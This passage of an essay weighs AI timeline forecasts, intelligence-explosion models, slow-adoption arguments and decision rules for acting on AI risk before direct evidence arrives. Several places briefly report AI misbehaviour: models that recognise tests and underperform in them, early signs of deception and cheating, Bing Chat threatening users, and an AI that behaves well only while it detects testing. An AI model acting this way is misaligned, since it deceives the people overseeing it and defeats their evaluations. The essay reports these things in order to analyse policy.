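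A radical empiricist would accept, at least provisionally, that the index rose faster, because METR measured it from the company's data. But there is no record of companies automating their research after their index doubled its pace, so the doubling gives no measured probability that Anthropic will do so. The redactions make this problem worse. These are reasonable objections to treating 47% as a finding, but they don't justify leaving an earlier estimate unchanged, because a company close to automating its research should show an AI-driven speed-up.

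### From a faster pace to a date

Lifland and colleagues began their November forecast by converting METR's figures into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, which is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). The same calculation with the low end of METR's range, 1.3, gives a speed-up of only about 1.2 times (1.3^0.8).

They then used several methods to forecast when AI could replace a company's human researchers. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027.

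The forecasters' most elaborate method used the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures. They kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date among these was February 2027. This applies Bayes' rule directly, but fewer than 400 of every 10,000 simulated futures had such a speed-up. These unusual futures may be a poor guide if the model was wrong about something more basic. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

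The forecasters' final estimates ranged from a 35% to a 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

| Step in the forecast | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast | Measurement, which outsiders can't fully check |
| The company's overall progress about doubled | METR's judgment, based partly on redacted data |
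| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | METR's judgment |
| Automated researchers will probably arrive in 2027 | Trend extrapolation and a model |
| AI will have a 35–65% chance of beating top experts before 2028 | A theory of how automated research speeds up, plus judgment |

The forecast dates for the later steps have changed a great deal. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group's model now predicted superintelligence in 2034, later than before. By April the forecasters had brought their dates for automated coding forward by more than a year, and in August they changed them only slightly. Frequent revision can be rational, but the size of these changes suggests that a reader in January should have allowed for a much wider range of dates than 2034 alone. Mowshowitz thinks many people updated too late, because Anthropic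 and OpenAI had been describing a similar speed-up for months.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar change for a different reason. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's recent success in mathematics has been observed, but the claim that AI research will follow is theoretical. A proof is easy to check, while an idea for training a better model may need an expensive experiment, so progress could come much sooner in mathematics than in AI research.

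Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel published on November 27. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he had argued that research needs computation to run experiments as well as people to design them. AI companies' spending on computation can be measured. But no company has ever had unlimited researchers and the same number of chips, so estimates of how much faster research would then go have to rely on theory.

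This disagreement is smaller than the median dates make it look. Erdil's 20% is odds of 1:4, and 35–65% is odds of about 1:2 to 2:1, so the odds differ by a factor of roughly two to seven, although Erdil's deadline is a year later and the definitions are not identical. Someone planning for the next two years would have to take the possibility seriously under either forecast.

### When AI produces more AI

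The two approaches disagree even more about what would happen after such a system arrived. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict automated research would compress many years of AI progress into months. These models depend on a feedback loop in which better software lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which then improve the software further.

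A simple version of the theory starts from a standard economic model of research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computation available to run AI researchers. The effective number of researchers is then A × C, and

growth rate of A = δ × (A × C)^λ / A^β

where δ is a constant, λ reflects how much extra researchers help, and β reflects how much harder new improvements become as the easy ones run out. If the number of chips stays the same, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

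Even a small difference between λ and β has a large effect. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last. If the first takes a year, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. That is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, but progress could become extremely fast before it does. If β exceeds λ by 0.2 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the tenth takes about three and a half times as long as the first. Nobody has measured either exponent well for AI research as a whole. METR's report of no strong diminishing returns is some evidence for the faster case, but it covers one company over a short time.

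People who expect an explosion usually describe it in stages. A reader of the newsletter Interconnects argued that automated research engineers are plausible within a few years, and that unassisted people would then need perhaps five more years to automate the rest of AI research. If the automated engineers made research five times as fast, those five years would become one. Kwa's model casts doubt on speed-ups like this one.

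The loop could extend to the whole economy if AI and robots could do nearly all work. Suppose an artificial worker costs $50,000 to build, including its share of chips and power plants, and earns $15,000 a year after running costs. Reinvesting all the earnings would increase the number of such workers by 30% a year, doubling it in about two and a half years. No economy can increase its human workforce that quickly. In a 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson used 30% annual growth in world output, about ten times the usual rate, as his threshold for explosive growth.

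The strongest objection concerns whatever stays scarce. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people must do the rest, output per person can rise by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

which is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90%, and 100 when it does 99%. Other limits, such as the supply of energy or the time needed for medical trials, would also remain after the last human task disappeared. The artificial worker's $15,000 would shrink as its competitors multiplied and these things became more expensive. So the theory needs near-complete automation as well as the right exponents, and direct evidence for either is still scarce.

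### Electricity, computers and normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published the best-known argument from precedent, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that its economic and social effects will take decades, because after a method is invented, companies must develop useful products, people must adopt them, and organizations must change how they work.

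Electricity is their main example. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got most of the benefit about 40 years later. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the belts and shafts. Productivity rose substantially only after they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not clearly pick up until the mid-1990s.

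Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a widely used program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in independent ones. They think such failures will keep people checking AI's work for a long time, even where the models improve quickly.

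This argument is strong for AI that people have to fit into existing organizations, but weaker for AI that could do that work itself by redesigning the factory, training its own replacements and finding its own mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted part of this point. In November 2025 they and several of the people behind *AI 2027* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if developed and deployed in the near future. Much of their disagreement about AI's impact is therefore about when strong AGI will arrive, and the history of electricity has little bearing on that.

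### Adoption in late 2026

So far, the spread of AI looks mostly normal. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

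Evidence from the wider economy is older and also shows little change. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* put American productivity growth at about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below the long-run average. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after excluding the effect of heavy investment.

AI companies' revenue growth has been much less normal. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. If revenue started at $100 billion a year and grew eightfold twice, it would reach $6.4 trillion, equal to about a fifth of the American economy. Within a few years, either revenue growth will fall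 sharply or AI's share of the economy will become obviously large.

Slow adoption is only weak evidence against a theory that predicts a break. Under the formula for scarce human work, going from no automation to 50% raises output per person at most twofold, while going from 90% to 99% raises it tenfold. If the theory is right, the largest effects come at the end, so an economy two years before the break could look much like today's. Suppose adoption this slow had an 80% chance if a break is coming and a 95% chance if AI is a normal technology. The likelihood ratio would be 0.84, which would lower a 50% belief in the break only to 46%.

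This doesn't support the theory either, because a normal technology would also look like this in its early years. A company that has automated most of its research would provide a better test. If progress there stays at its present pace, then β is probably too large or something else is holding research back, and the theory has failed in the case where it should work best. If the pace keeps doubling, the example of electric motors becomes much less relevant.

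| Approach | Arrival | Impact | Most damaging observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory with fast feedback (Lifland and colleagues) | Automated researchers probably in 2027, and a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Years of progress in months, then rapid change everywhere | A company automates nearly all its AI research and progress does not speed up |
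| Theory with slower feedback (Erdil) | Median of 2040 for full automation, with a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 | Potentially very large, but later | AI surpasses all experts by 2028 with little growth in computation |
| Radical empiricism | No date, only short extensions of measured trends in real work | Ordinary productivity growth until the data show otherwise | Automated researchers arrive while measured success on real work still looks modest |
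| Precedent (*AI as Normal Technology*) | Rapid progress on benchmarks, with AGI uncertain | Large, but spread over decades | Most firms hand over most of their work within a few years and productivity growth rises several times over |

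## Whether to act before direct evidence arrives

Companies and governments have to choose policies on AI before anyone knows which of these forecasts is right. The choice depends on the probabilities, but also on how much harm a precaution would prevent and what its downsides would be.

Suppose a precaution costs C and is certain to prevent a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the precaution is worth taking if

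p × L > C

so the threshold for action is a probability of C/L. For the earlier $1 billion precaution against $100 billion of damage, that is 1%. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates of extinction from AI fell on either side of this figure, at 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI specialists. The two groups would therefore disagree about a precaution against extinction with the same ratio of cost to loss. Both would take one against a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, since even the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.1% chance of causing that.

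### What the simple rule leaves out

Few precautions are certain to work. If this one removed only a fifth of the risk, the threshold would rise from 1% to 5%. Forecasts rarely help estimate how much a precaution would reduce the risk. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change that probability. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how the expected arrival date would shift under different levels of investment.

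The rule also treats the choice as now or never, when a government may be able to wait and learn more. Suppose it waits for a test that will show for certain whether the technology is dangerous, and takes the precaution only if it is. Let p now be the probability that the technology is dangerous, and w the chance that, if it is, the harm comes before the test result. The average cost of waiting is

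p × [(1 − w) × C + w × L]

and waiting is cheaper than acting now if this is less than C. The table shows the results when the loss is 100 times the cost of the precaution.

| Probability of danger | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of learning too late is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 1% |

A government that puts the danger at 2% may do better to wait if the evidence will probably come in time, even though 2% is above the simple threshold. If it puts the danger at 50%, it should wait only if it is almost certain to get a warning.

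Waiting keeps options open, but some options disappear in the meantime. Nobody can undo an extinction, and a company cannot take back a model it has released for anyone to download. Laws can be hard to reverse too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. A precaution that is easy to lift therefore needs less evidence than a permanent one.

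Precautions often protect people other than those who pay for them. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure, because much of the harm from AI may fall on people who neither make nor buy it. If a company would bear only a fiftieth of the loss in the example, its threshold for acting would be 50% instead of 1%. Officials, in contrast, can act too readily when other people pay for their rules. Sarma and colleagues note that the cost of following regulations favors large companies over startups, and that nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

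### The case for acting on theory

*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, 2026) needs only small probabilities to answer philosophers who confidently dismiss the risk from AI. Chappell argues that people will probably build artificial superintelligence eventually, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long, Chappell argues, and even slow progress could gradually leave people without power. Chappell thinks a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade is enough to call for urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which ones.

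The 1% in this argument is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance of disaster. If its arrival would have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the combined risk is 0.1%, which justifies only precautions that cost less than a thousandth of the loss. That could still justify a great deal of research, but it would be a much weaker reason to stop AI development.

One commenter replied that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, because today's language models cannot notice which abilities they lack and learn them efficiently. The commenter cited Ada Lovelace's 1843 warning against exaggerated ideas about Babbage's planned computer. Chappell answered that people in Lovelace's time could have been 99% sure of meeting an obstacle and still have seen an unusually good chance of rapid progress. He also thought it incredible to deny that the present is among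 the 100 greatest periods of breakthroughs in computing before superintelligence. If superintelligence is equally likely to emerge in each of those periods, the chance for this one is 1%.

The same commenter argued that many people already work on AI risk and that nobody can usefully study a machine that doesn't exist. This is a separate objection about whether the precaution works, so it would matter even if the danger were large. It is less convincing for research on existing systems, because researchers can use them to test some of the steps in theories about future AI.

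Skeptics such as Williams want extraordinary evidence for claims like the one that this is the most important century in history. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky calculates one prior for that claim of about one in a thousand, while his own estimate is 15% to 30%. Moving from one in a thousand to 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176. But if the prior that a technology is dangerous were also one in a thousand, a ratio of only about 10 would raise it to the 1% threshold. Evidence can therefore justify a precaution even when the danger is still unlikely.

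The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says officials face an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if officials wait for better evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make prevention impossible. According to the 2026 edition, evidence comes slowly because AI companies keep much of what they know private, their internal systems are more capable than the ones outsiders can study, and some models can tell a test from real use. Legislation usually takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month.

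Waiting produces some evidence. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year, when researchers saw early signs of deception and cheating in advanced models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm could be severe, but postpones addressing some risks that depend on abilities AI doesn't yet have. One reason is that AI abilities usually improve without large jumps if the resources behind them grow smoothly. Another is that engineers can design better protections once they know how an ability arises. In terms of the table, postponing assumes that the chance of learning too late is small, and it becomes riskier if AI research speeds up.

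### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress had urged him to veto it, partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a very high standard of evidence favors inaction, because the available evidence is a biased sample.

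Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a disaster may have no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* made nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986. Casper and colleagues add that companies with a stake in the rules employ or fund many AI researchers. A prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had industry ties that the article did not list.

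Some advocates of acting before direct evidence arrives compare demands for that evidence to those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which asked for more proof in order to delay regulation. But a company's bad motive for demanding evidence doesn't show that the evidence exists. The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it looks, because the industry was disputing direct evidence of harm. By 1965 researchers had compared the death rates of smokers and nonsmokers. The ozone layer is a better precedent for acting on theory, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it.

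### The case for waiting

The most general argument for waiting is that an unjustified probability can support almost any policy. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and they also think such a policy would lack legitimacy. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. The first figure could seem to justify halting AI development, and they see no sound method for choosing between the two probabilities. But even 800,000 expected deaths would justify a large research program, so some decisions don't depend on which probability is used.

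The problem gets worse if the possible loss has no limit. Some people count every life that extinction would prevent, even in the distant future. As L grows, the threshold C/L falls toward zero, and a large enough loss can justify any precaution.

Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, and the stranger's threat that Karnofsky and Ord argued about is one version. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's wager that people should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because the reward would be infinite. As *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* explains, the mugger instead offers a finite but enormous reward in exchange for a wallet. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and the victim thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger will keep the promise. If the mugger promises a quadrillion dollars, the offer has an expected value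 of $1,000, and a victim who follows the simple rule should accept. If the victim thinks the chance is even smaller, the mugger can promise more.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* replies that risks of one in ten, one in a hundred, or even a few orders of magnitude less are too large to count as Pascal's mugging, though it suggests that one in ten billion might be small enough. The relevant figure is how much an action changes the probability. A government that could halve a 1% risk is therefore not in a Pascalian situation, but a donor who could reduce that risk by only a billionth of its size may be.

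*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* finds two flaws in the original wager. Rival religions promise opposite rewards, and people reason badly about infinities and very small probabilities. The first flaw could also apply to precautions against AI, since pausing one careful company might prevent a disaster or let a careless one get ahead. If a precaution's likely effect is tiny, nobody can be sure that it will help rather than harm. These replies are convincing for anyone who accepts a risk near 1%, but they don't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone has good reason to give that number.

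Early rules may also fit the wrong technology. Some governments place extra requirements on developers whose models take more than a set amount of computation to train. These thresholds don't count the extra computation that newer reasoning models use before they answer. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for rules that only require companies to register or report, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to delay rules about what companies may build or release.

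### Policies that need no agreed probability

Casper and colleagues would start with rules designed to produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents, publishing risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. Companies may not volunteer this evidence, because lawyers commonly warn them that a written record of a danger could help an opponent in court. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise recommends policies that speed up scientific understanding, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks governments to set up reporting by AI developers to help researchers.

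The earlier formula shows what such evidence could be worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous and, if it is, a 15% chance of learning too late. The government should then take the $1 billion precaution now, because waiting would cost about $1.6 billion on average. If better reporting cut the 15% to 5%, waiting would cost only $595 million on average, so the reporting would be worth buying for up to $405 million. Radical empiricists have a further reason to support it, because it produces the observations they require.

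Governments and companies can also agree in advance on what they will do if a certain ability appears. These "if-then commitments" let people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous support the same plan, because the burdensome measures begin only if the ability appears. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, several of which included such commitments. Some companies also added safeguards without proof that a new model would help novices make biological weapons, because they could not rule it out. But most such plans are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models performed worse in tests than elsewhere. Tests might therefore miss an ability that should trigger a commitment.

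Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for early AGI the way governments prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. They also recommend setting triggers for reconsidering the plans, such as an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Either would undermine a policy that assumed AGI was far away.

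The first trigger could come soon. A two-week project takes about 80 working hours, five times METR's 16-hour horizon from spring 2026. Horizons would grow fivefold in about eight months at the recent doubling time, or about 16 months at the long-run rate, though only at 50% reliability. The second trigger is harder to judge. For example, the 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents doesn't mean that they did 46% of the company's research.

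Sarma and colleagues warn against turning triggers into trip wires that automatically set off a response. The right threshold or response is hard to choose in advance, and people will dispute what a result means. They add that AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. Triggers that lead only to a review could also be ignored. A deadline for a public decision would make that harder, while leaving the decision itself open.

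The right evidence to wait for also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can do in pre-release tests. Governments can wait for observed job losses before helping displaced workers, but they have to build the programs years earlier. Some preparations, such as hiring technical experts and improving the ability to test AI, would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050. If it arrives within a year or two, many of these preparations will not be ready.

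Narayanan and Kapoor also favor policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. One reader answered that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Reporting and testing are clearly useful if the risk is negligible, but they may be far too weak if it is high. People who put the danger at 50% and people who put it at 0.01% will still disagree about whether it justifies slowing AI development.

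### The Asilomar meeting

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that an experiment might turn a harmless microbe into a new cause of disease, although nobody had seen this happen. In 1974 a group of leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Grace notes in a case study of the meeting that the technology was only a few years old and progressing quickly.

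Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar meeting decided to let most recombinant DNA research resume under strict rules, despite outspoken opposition from some well-known participants. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them, and scientists were to postpone the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976, and other countries adopted similar rules. As researchers gained experience without finding the harm they had feared, the NIH relaxed its guidelines. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), written by two of the meeting's organizers twenty years later, described the meeting as the start of an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy.

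The absence of an epidemic doesn't show that the rules prevented one. The original danger was probably small, since the research remained safe after the rules became looser. The precaution may still have been sensible, because it delayed most of the work by only months and the scientists could relax it as they learned more.

A similar agreement on AI would be harder to reach. The biologists worked in a fairly small field, and many depended on government grants, which officials could use to enforce the rules. AI companies compete for enormous profits, and governments see AI as a source of national power. The biologists could also make experiments safer with sealed rooms and weakened bacteria while they studied the risk. Developers can isolate an AI system from the internet, but they would learn much less about its dangers if it behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.
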